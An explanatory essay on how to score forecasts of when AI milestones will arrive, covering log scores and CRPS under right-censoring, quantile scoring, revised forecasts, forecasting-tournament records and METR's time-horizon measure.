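A named year can also refer to different parts of the same forecast. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord described Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. The forecast's most likely single year (the *mode*) was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The *median*, the date by which he gave a 50% chance, was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and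 latest 10%, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

The mode comes earliest because delays can be much longer than the time saved by moving fast. A commenter on Ord's essay *broad timelines* compares this to a project that would take four months if every step went to plan, but that a sensible person would expect to take six.

Confusing a mode with a median can make a forecast seem to have changed when it hasn't. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, criticizes several newspapers for comparing the group's old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, but measuring from the old mode of 2027 adds about a year to the change.

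### Cumulative probability and survival probability

A full date forecast is a distribution over all possible dates. The *cumulative probability*, *F*(*t*), is the probability that the event will have happened by time *t*. The *survival probability* is the probability that it won't have:

*S*(*t*) = 1 − *F*(*t*)

The name "survival function" for *S* comes from medicine, where the event is often a death. For Kokotajlo's forecast, *F* at the end of 2028 is about 0.27 and *S* is about 0.73. The density, *f*(*t*), is the slope of *F*, or the probability per year around time *t*.

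The log score then has two cases.

Log score = −ln *f*(*t*) if the event happened at time *t*, before the evaluation date

Log score = −ln *S*(*c*) if it had not happened by the evaluation date *c*

In the second case the event is *right-censored*, meaning that the evaluator knows only that its date is later than *c*. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) derives both lines by cutting off the forecast at the same place as the observation. This combines all the probability after *c* into a single outcome, "later", and the forecaster gets an ordinary log score for that outcome. Whether they put that probability in the 2030s or the 2090s does not affect the score yet.

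Metaculus scores date questions in much the same way. According to its *Scores FAQ*, it uses the density for a date inside the question's range and treats anything beyond the range as a yes-or-no question. It also adds a small constant to every density, so nobody gets an infinite penalty for ruling out a date. The size of a density depends on the unit of time, so switching from years to months adds ln 12, or 2.48, to every log score for an event that happened. The difference between two forecasters' scores stays the same, so an evaluator should report that difference.

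### Two forecasters after two years without the event

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, predict when an AI system will first pass some fixed test. Each assumes a constant yearly *hazard*, which means that if the event hasn't happened yet, its chance of happening in the next year is always the same. A's median is 3 years, which implies a 21% chance each year. B's is 15 years, which implies 4.5%. With a constant hazard and a median of *m* years,

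*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*m*) and *f*(*t*) = (ln 2 / *m*) × *S*(*t*)

Two years later, no system has passed. The table compares this with what would have followed if one had passed at exactly two years.

| | A (median 3 years) | B (median 15 years) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*(2) | 0.63 | 0.91 | 1.45 to 1 for B |
| Log score, no event by 2 years | 0.46 | 0.09 | |
| *f*(2) | 0.146 | 0.042 | 3.5 to 1 for A |
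| Log score, event at 2 years | 1.93 | 3.17 | |

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability one forecaster gave the outcome divided by the probability the other gave it. After two years without the event, the ratio is only 1.45 to 1 in B's favour, so someone who found A and B equally credible at the start should still give A a 41% chance of being the better guide. If the event still hasn't happened after three years, which is A's median, the ratio is 1.74 to 1. It reaches 10 to 1 after about twelve and a half years.

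No rival could do much better than B. Someone certain that the event would never happen gives two years without it a probability of 1, which is 1.59 times A's 0.63. When an event has not happened, the evidence against a forecaster can never exceed 1 ÷ *S*, where *S* is the forecaster's own survival probability. Someone who gave a 95% chance by the end of 2027 has an *S* of 0.05 on that date, and could face odds of up to 20 to 1 if the event has not happened. Kokotajlo's *S* of 0.73 at the end of 2028 limits the odds against him to 1.37 to 1.

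Most early announcements that a forecast has failed are therefore premature. In November 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, that AGI was not coming in 2027. The AI 2027 scenario was then seven months old. When it came out, Kokotajlo's median was about three years away, like A's. On A's curve, seven months without the event favour B by only 1.11 to 1, so the passing of time had added almost nothing to the case against the scenario. Marcus was responding mainly to Kokotajlo's own move to later dates, and he also had other arguments, which an evaluator can judge separately.

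A year later, the forecasts had moved back toward 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying that the intelligence explosion, a rapid run of AI improving AI, seems to be coming "in 2027 after all". This is another forecast, so it doesn't show that the original date was right. Zvi Mowshowitz responded to the same updates in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. He put the chance of a superintelligence that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warned against treating that year as the baseline.

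Ord worries about the opposite mistake, that 2027 will pass without incident and people will dismiss everyone associated with the scenario. He observes that many people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The log score considers only the density at the date when the event happened. If a forecaster put almost all their probability in March 2028 and the event came in April, the log score could be as bad as if they had put it in 2048. The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, gives credit for being close. It adds up the Brier scores for the question "Will the event have happened by *s*?" over every date *s*:

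CRPS = ∫ (1{*s* ≥ *t*} − *F*(*s*))² d*s*

The term 1{*s* ≥ *t*} is 0 for dates before the event and 1 from the event onwards. The score is in units of time, and lower is better. If a forecaster is certain of a single date, the score is the time between that date and the event. If the event comes at two years and the integral runs over all dates, A scores 0.96 years and B scores 9.0 years.

When the event hasn't happened, the evaluator stops the integral at the evaluation date. Every answer so far is "no", so the formula becomes the integral of *F*(*s*)² from 0 to *c*. With a constant hazard *h* = ln 2 / *m*, this works out to

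*c* − 2(1 − e^(−*hc*))/*h* + (1 − e^(−2*hc*))/(2*h*)

After two years without the event, A scores about 0.102 and B about 0.005, a difference of 0.097 years, or about five weeks. The ratio of two CRPS values is not a likelihood ratio, so these scores are not 20-to-1 evidence for B. If the event had come after one year, the scores at the same two-year cut-off would have been 0.52 for A and 0.87 for B.

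The two scores also differ sharply when an event happens near the cut-off. If a system passed the test on the last day of the second year, the CRPS up to that day would be unchanged, at 0.102 and 0.005, but the log score, which otherwise favours B by 1.45 to 1, would favour A by 3.5 to 1. The log score is better for measuring how strongly the evidence supports each forecaster, and the CRPS is better for describing how far off they were. Metaculus most wants to forecast rare, consequential events, so it prefers the log score for its sensitivity to extreme probabilities.

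### A test with five artificial forecasters

A scoring method is hard to check with real forecasters because nobody knows in advance which of them should score best. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, used invented forecasters instead. The three work at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, where a flood forecast might cover only the next seven days and the river often stays below the flood level for that whole period.

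In one simulation, each of 10,000 products has a lifetime made up of three random stages that average three months, two months and one month. Of the five forecasters, Lucy knows only the overall distribution of lifetimes. Muli also knows how long each product's first stage lasted, and Hannah knows the lengths of the first two. All three make the best possible forecast from what they know. Penny and Omar know as much as Hannah but misjudge the last stage. Penny thinks it averages half a month, so her forecasts are too early, and Omar thinks it averages three months, so his are too late. A sound score must therefore put Hannah first and Muli ahead of Lucy.

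| Score (lower is better) | Lucy | Muli | Hannah | Penny | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, all lifetimes known | 1.374 | 0.949 | 0.495 | 0.576 | 1.001 |
| CRPS, cut off at 12 months | 1.339 | 0.920 | 0.479 | 0.558 | 0.943 |
| CRPS, cut off at 6 months | 0.627 | 0.440 | 0.232 | 0.275 | 0.380 |
| Log score, cut off at 12 months | 2.243 | 1.827 | 0.969 | 1.260 | 1.397 |
| Log score, cut off at 6 months | 1.475 | 1.140 | 0.546 | 0.711 | 0.786 |
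| CRPS, only products that failed within 4 months | 1.749 | 0.841 | 0.315 | 0.237 | 1.127 |

The first five rows all pass, but Omar has the better CRPS at 6 months and Muli has the better one at 12. Taggart and colleagues traced this reversal to individual dates. Omar's extra information makes his probabilities better for dates up to about six and a half months, but beyond seven months his habit of predicting late failures outweighs this advantage. The log score puts Omar ahead at both cut-offs. A proper score reliably favors the forecaster whose probabilities are right, but it doesn't guarantee a fixed order among forecasters who are wrong in different ways, as most real AI forecasters probably are.

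The scoring method in the last row fails because it covers only the 21% of products that had already broken. Every case in that sample happened early, so early predictions look good and Penny ranks first. Someone who checks AI timelines by listing capabilities that have arrived and asking who predicted them makes the same mistake, and will give good scores to forecasters who always say "soon".

A subtler version, which medical researchers have used, applies the full CRPS to events that have happened and the cut-off version to the rest. With a cut-off of two months, it also ranks Penny (0.005) ahead of Hannah (0.007). It penalises probability on dates after the cut-off only when the event happens before the cut-off, so forecasters score best by pretending that nothing can happen long after it. A score's use in medicine does not guarantee that it is proper. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival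 Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) notes that several popular measures for censored data are not proper, including variants of one that checks only whether the predicted order of events was right.

### Medians can be scored, but mean dates cannot

Many forecasters give only a summary, such as a median. Taggart and colleagues proved that an evaluator can score medians fairly at a fixed cut-off, along with other *quantiles*, such as the date by which the forecaster gives a 10% chance. For the quantile at level α, with forecast date *x* and event date *t*, the penalty is

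α(*t* − *x*) if the event comes after *x*, and (1 − α)(*x* − *t*) if it comes before

At a cut-off, the evaluator replaces any later date, in the forecast or the outcome, with the cut-off. After two years without the event, A's median of 3, B's median of 15 and the unknown event date all become 2. Both forecasters get a penalty of zero, so their scores for the median are tied. After five years without the event, A's median stays at 3, while B's median and the event date become 5. A now gets a penalty of 0.5 × 2 = 1, and B still gets zero.

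Early quantiles can be scored sooner. A's 10% date is about 0.46 years away and B's is 2.28 years away, so after two years without the event, A already has a penalty of 0.1 × 1.54, or about 0.15. This is a good reason to ask forecasters for their 10%, 50% and 90% dates, as Grace and colleagues did with half of the AI researchers they surveyed.

No scoring method with a fixed cut-off can reward forecasters for honestly reporting a mean, or "expected", date. Suppose two forecasters both spread a 90% chance evenly over the next five years, but the first puts the remaining 10% at year 11 and the second puts it at year 50. Their medians are both about 2.8 years, but their means are 3.35 and 7.25 years. With a ten-year cut-off, their forecasts are identical on everything an evaluator can observe. Any score that made 3.35 the best report for the first forecaster would therefore also make it the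 best report for the second, whose mean is 7.25. Taggart and colleagues proved the general result with a similar argument.

Long tails make this a practical problem in AI. A commenter on Ord's essay gives the 10th-to-90th-percentile range of Kokotajlo's forecast for superintelligence as 2027 to 2195. The mean of such a forecast depends heavily on how far the last 10% of the probability extends past 2195, and if any of that probability is assigned to "never", the mean is infinite.

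Scoring forecasters on their means can give a misleading ranking even when every date is known. When Taggart and colleagues scored the five forecasters' mean dates by the average size of the miss, Penny (0.706) beat Hannah (0.729). When they scored the medians the same way, Hannah (0.686) was again ahead of Penny (0.754).

### Choosing the cut-off in advance

The evaluation date must not depend on how the forecasts are doing. Jonkers and colleagues' general method assumes that the reason observation ends gives no extra information about when the event will happen. Evaluations of AI forecasts often violate this assumption, because sceptics are most likely to write them after a disappointing year and enthusiasts after a breakthrough. If the test in the example were passed just after the second anniversary, a review published the day before the pass would favour B, and one published the day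 after it would favour A.

The simplest fix is to set the scoring dates when recording the forecasts, for example every December 31 until 2040, and to publish the result each time. Evaluators of old forecasts can't do this, but they can show the scores for every possible cut-off. Taggart and colleagues explained Muli and Omar's reversal by plotting the average Brier score separately for each date, which makes it obvious when a ranking depends on one convenient choice of date.

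### "Never" and "no earlier than"

Some forecasters think the event may never happen. Their *F* levels off below 1, and the cut-off scores need no change, because "never" simply joins the lump of probability after the evaluation date. Suppose C gives a 40% chance that no system will ever pass the test, and otherwise agrees with A. Then

*S*(2) = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.63 = 0.78

and C's log score after two years without the event is 0.25, between B's 0.09 and A's 0.46. However long the wait, C's survival probability never falls below 0.4, so the evidence against C from the event not happening can never exceed 2.5 to 1. Someone completely certain of "never" gets a perfect log score of 0 at every evaluation until the event happens, and an infinite one if it does. Time can refute that forecast but can't confirm it.

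One-sided claims have a similar advantage. The roboticist Rodney Brooks attaches "no earlier than" dates to many of his predictions. Taken literally, "no earlier than 2035" means a survival probability of 1 at every date before 2035 and no forecast after that. For each year before 2035 in which the event doesn't happen, the claim scores better than any forecast that gave the event some chance of happening. An evaluator can instead treat the claim as an answer to the yes-or-no question of whether the event will happen before 2035, assign it a probability of perhaps 5%, and compare that with other people's probabilities. The claim should get no credit for the years after 2035.

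A forecast that something will happen "by 2030" can come true at any time before the deadline but can fail only at the deadline, so an early review of many such forecasts will find only successes among those already settled. The evaluator should wait for every deadline to pass, or ask the forecaster for the probability that each event will happen by earlier dates.

### Forecasts that change

Forecasters should update when they learn something, so evaluators have to decide which version to score. Scoring only the last version rewards people for waiting, and critics can make almost anyone look foolish by picking the worst one. Metaculus scores every version and weights each score by how long that version stood.

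Suppose a forecaster starts with A's curve and after 18 months switches to one with a median of ten years from then. After two years without the event, the first version has a log score of 0.462 and the second 0.035. The first stood for three quarters of the time, so the overall score is

0.75 × 0.462 + 0.25 × 0.035 = 0.355

On its own, the second version would look better than B's 0.09, but it covered only six months. If B had restated the same forecast at 18 months, that version would have scored 0.02. A fair comparison of two forecasters uses the versions that were current on the same days.

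The weights also have to be fixed beforehand. Suppose a question asks whether something will happen within two years, and a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that it happens at the end of the first year and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance that it happens at the end of the second, for a total of 36%. If the evaluator averages scores only over the time the question was open, the first-year forecast counts fully when the event comes early and counts half otherwise. The expected weight is then 0.20 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.28 on "yes" and 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32 on "no". The forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 0.28 ÷ 0.60, or 47%, in the first year, despite believing the chance is 36%. Metaculus prevents this by averaging over the question's full scheduled length and counting the time after an early resolution as zero.

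Kokotajlo's score depends heavily on which version of his forecast is used. According to the AI Futures Project's history, his median for AGI was 2027 from December 2022 to February 2025. It then moved to 2028, to the end of 2029 in August 2025, and to December 2030 by January 2026. He held the 2027 median for 26 of those 37 months, so it should get about 70% of the weight for the period. Scoring only one version would leave out either the 2027 median or nearly a year of revisions.

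Older entries in the history need more careful interpretation. The 2018 median of 2070 is a reconstruction from a 30% chance by 2040, and the 2030 median from November 2020 was for a "point of no return", which may not be the same event as AGI. The 2026 updates also use a different target. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, but for an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again in August. If an evaluator added these numbers to the AGI series, they would see a large reversal that is partly due to the change in target.

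### How little one event can show

Metaculus warns that a score on a single question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, as the example of A and B shows. Even if A's curve is exactly right, there is a 63% chance that nothing happens in the first two years, in which case the evidence favours B. Waiting for the event reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The log score favours A if the event comes within about 8.7 years and B if it comes later. If A is right, there is still a 13% chance that B gets the better score, and if B is right, there is a 33% chance that A does.

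An evaluator could decide between A and B by scoring more events. If A and B disagreed in the same way about many unrelated events, and the evaluator followed each one for two years, about 10 events would on average produce 20-to-1 evidence for A if A were right, and about 14 would do the same for B if B were right. But AI milestones are rarely unrelated, because one advance in training methods can bring several forward at once. Ten milestones may therefore provide little more evidence than two or three independent ones. When a forecast's main date is decades away, intermediate milestones can still help if the forecaster gave probabilities for them beforehand.

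## Judging long-range date forecasts by earlier results

Many AGI forecasters give no probabilities for earlier milestones, so evaluators have to use other near-term results. Some check how a forecaster did on questions that have already resolved, and use that record to decide how much to trust their long-range dates. Others measure how fast AI is improving on a test, and extrapolate to estimate when it will reach the distant capability. A forecaster's record doesn't determine whether the trend they cite is a good one, although people often run these two inferences together.

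Trusting a forecaster's distant dates because of their record assumes that the record reflects skill more than luck, and that the same skill works over decades. The assumptions behind extending a trend are visible in the arithmetic. If an indicator stands at *H*₀ today and doubles every *d* months, it will reach a level *H* after

*d* × log₂(*H* / *H*₀) months

The evaluator needs a reliable current measurement of the indicator, a doubling time that will stay the same, and the level of the indicator at which the distant event happens. That level is usually the hardest to get, because nobody knows which test score corresponds to AGI.

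### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best evidence about forecasters' records comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants were superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred. Of the benchmarks involved, MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

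| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The four outcomes weren't independent, because better language models raised all four results at once. The evidence in the experts' favour is therefore probably closer in strength to a single row than to the roughly 65 to 1 obtained by multiplying the four ratios.

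The superforecasters did better on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, while the actual price was $7.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

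Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". The Institute says this is because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat "no change", but they didn't beat "the trend continues". Participants did show some skill, since a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

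The Institute then checked whether the more accurate participants held particular views about long-range risks, such as the risk that AI poses to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The check compared accuracy on near questions with opinions about 2100, because nobody can yet measure accuracy about 2100. Accurate forecasters held a range of opinions, so their records give no reason to prefer one opinion over another. The result doesn't show that short-range skill is useless for long-range questions, since some of these forecasters may still turn out to be better at them. Luck on the 38 questions would also push any real correlation toward zero.

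The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 (0.99 ÷ 0.91).

### Why short-range skill may not last

Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* gives reasons to doubt that good short-range forecasters are also good at longer ranges. Short-range forecasters learn from frequent feedback, which they can't get on questions about 2050. They may also learn habits that work only over short periods, such as expecting things to change slowly.

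Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, a forecaster who correctly says 2% every year will have a worse record than one who says almost zero. There is a 67% chance that 20 years pass without the catastrophe. After those 20 years, a forecaster who always said 0.1% has a total log score of 0.02, against 0.40 for the one who said 2% (lower is better). If the catastrophe happens the following year, the totals become 6.9 and 4.3. A record made up mostly of years without a catastrophe can therefore favour the wrong forecaster for a long time. The success of "no change" in the tournament came partly from such questions.

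There is little evidence about the accuracy of long-range forecasts. Sempere quotes Philip Tetlock, a pioneer of forecasting tournaments, as writing that experts' accuracy in his early research declined toward chance about five years out. In a later study, experts who predicted slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07, where 0 is perfect. But if 8% of the predicted events happened, assigning every event an 8% probability would have scored about the same.

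In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's paper *How We're Predicting AI* examined 95 past predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of them put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. The finding the paper became known for, that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. The research group AI Impacts later pointed out the error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

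The cluster at 15 to 25 years is a good reason to ask what evidence supports a forecast of "about 20 years", but a weaker reason to reject it. Many of the 95 predicted dates had not yet arrived in 2012, and earlier forecasters' mistakes don't show that today's evidence is equally poor.

### LEAP and the date 2050

LEAP, the monthly expert survey, addresses some of these problems by asking the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project. The second survey had answers from 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 policy think tank researchers), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

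Asking the same people a question again separates changes of mind from changes in who answered. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's impact by 2040 in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, using a ten-level scale with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

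The panel's much-quoted AGI date of 2050 also comes from the spring survey. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

Leaving out the condition makes the forecast look more confident than it was. A single forecaster who gave the experts' median answers would have these overall probabilities:

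| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 0.50 = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% |

This forecaster's overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057 or 2058, not 2050. The panel's figure could differ, because the median of its members' overall probabilities may not equal the product of the two medians. An evaluator with the individual answers should multiply each person's probabilities before taking the median.

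### METR's time horizon

LEAP also asks about indicators, and the best known is the *time horizon* measured by METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks (2025)* introduced it as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate at each task length. With a standard logistic curve on a logarithmic time scale,

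P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually work several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than someone who already knows the code.

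In March 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of about an hour. METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

LEAP asked forecasters to predict the 80% horizon at the end of 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. METR's May result was 3 hours 6 minutes, up from 1.5 hours in April. It had already passed the public's median and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months left. The comparison depends on the source, because Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives four hours for the same model, which would be above all three medians.

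The expert median implies a doubling about every 216 days, which is slower than any of METR's published trends. The panel was also cautious about when models would reach a longer horizon. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. From 3.1 hours in May 2026, the horizon would reach eight hours in early November 2026 if it doubled every 131 days, METR's estimate for models since 2023, or in early February 2027 if it doubled every 196 days, METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019. Forecasters who said 2030 were in effect predicting a sharp slowdown.

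### When the tasks change

METR has changed its tasks twice, and such a change can raise or lower a forecaster's score even if the pace of AI progress stays the same. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced the original set with a larger one in January. The doubling time for the whole period barely changed, from 195.8 to 196.5 days, but the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models, leaving out some that were no longer available and some that had been far from the frontier. Most of the new values were within the old confidence intervals.

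The change doesn't affect the comparison between April and May 2026, because both results come from the January set, but it would have affected a trend-following rule's prediction. The table extends each of METR's trends from 1.5 hours on April 20 to the end of the year. METR calculated the doubling times for the 50% horizon but finds that the 80% horizon follows a very similar trend.

| Basis of the forecast | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
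|---|---|
| All models since 2019, either task set | 3.7 hours |
| Models since 2023, old tasks | 4.4 hours |
| Models since 2023, new tasks | 5.8 hours |
| LEAP's median expert | 3.4 hours |

The new tasks alone add 1.4 hours to the forecast. The November set could cause a similar problem when LEAP's question resolves, unless the Institute specifies which set counts. Combining results from different sets is risky for the same reason. For example, going from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 implies a doubling every 4.2 months rather than 3.6, but the one-hour and 27-hour results come from different tasks.

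Long horizons are also hard to measure. The January set has few tasks that the newest models can't do, and METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. LEAP avoids some of this difficulty by using the 80% horizon, which is well below 16 hours.

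Uncertainty about human working times adds to the error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

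How much a factor of 2.3 matters depends on the forecast. It separates an easy success from a clear failure on LEAP's question, but it shifts a date ten doublings away by only about four months in either direction at the current pace. A doubling time of 165 days instead of 131 would delay that date by almost a year. ErnestScribbler's result is therefore encouraging for long-range forecasts, but the analysis varied the human times and not the choice of tasks, which can matter more, as METR's January revision showed.

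A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If models passed quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range, a trend that includes it will make later doublings look easier than they are. Outside this range, difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm, which supports measuring progress in doublings for the longer tasks in that data.

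*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can rank models but can't show how far apart they are. If so, even a perfectly straight line on METR's chart would not show that AI is improving at a steady rate.

### A Millennium Prize Problem, fourteen years before the deadline

In August and September 2025, the expert panel in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) put the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 60%. Only one of these seven famous mathematical problems had been solved at the time of the survey. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every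 step. Because the survey question includes "substantially assist", an evaluator doesn't have to decide how much credit belongs to Alpöge.

Scored as a yes-or-no forecast, 60% gets a Brier score of 0.16, which is decent. It would have got the same score if the proof had come in December 2040, so the score doesn't reflect how early the proof came, which was the most surprising part. A forecaster who reached 60% by assuming the same chance of a solution in each year the problem remained open would have given about a 7% chance of a solution by November 20, 2026.

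The proof came soon after AI's gold at the mathematics olympiad, which the 2022 tournament's participants had also thought very unlikely. These results are good evidence that forecasters underestimated AI in mathematics. They are weaker evidence that 2050 is too late for AGI, because a computer can check answers in mathematics but not in most office work. Panelists also gave the 2050 date about six months before the proof. If LEAP repeats the AGI question, their answers will show how much weight they give the proof.

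### Agreeing about next year, disagreeing by decades

Some critics object that benchmarks measure the wrong thing. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are too unlike real work to show whether AI will transform the economy. The tasks are scored automatically and involve no other agents, few involve scarce resources, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. METR's own paper lists many of these limits. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that the tasks cover only software and that succeeding half the time is a low standard.

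The reliability objection has some force. In May the best model had a 50% horizon of around 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. A logistic curve through those two points would put the model's 95% horizon at about half an hour and its 99% horizon at about four minutes. The last two figures are extrapolations, and METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure 99% accurately.

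Evidence from inside AI companies shows that AI does much worse at ordinary work than on tests. Naam estimates that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's measure would predict tasks 33 times as long at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. But a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which would take 18 months at the current rate. The gap would delay AGI by decades only if AI improved much more slowly at real work than on tests.

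Naam argues that it does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some evidence against this. Agents completed an estimated 23% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents in October did better on the longer tasks (35%) than agents in March had done on tasks half as long (23%), so the length they could handle at that level of success more than doubled in seven months. However, Naam's claim concerns the length of task that agents can complete with an 80% success rate, which may be growing more slowly. Researchers may also give agents different work as the agents improve.

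Suppose two forecasters, D and E, agree that the 50% horizon is now 27 hours and will double every 3.6 months through 2027. D thinks AGI will arrive when AI can do tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours), while E thinks it will arrive when AI can do tasks that take a person ten years (20,000 working hours).

D: 3.6 × log₂(167 / 27) = 9.5 months

E: 3.6 × log₂(20,000 / 27) = 34 months

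D and E differ 120-fold in what they require, but this separates their dates by only about two years. Their dates can differ by decades if E also thinks that AI is improving much more slowly at work that needs judgement. If the horizon for that work is also 27 hours but doubles only every three years, E's date moves to about 2055. D and E still make the same prediction for METR's checkable tasks in 2027, so next year's scores will give a likelihood ratio of 1, whatever they are. Sarma and colleagues describe real disagreements of this kind among people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data.

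Benchmarks can still rule some dates out. LEAP's definition requires an AGI to outperform most professionals in software, among other fields, so repeated failure on ordinary software tasks would show that AGI hasn't arrived. *Second Thoughts' Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* similarly argues that METR's original study is evidence against the most aggressive AGI forecasts but not evidence for AGI within five years.

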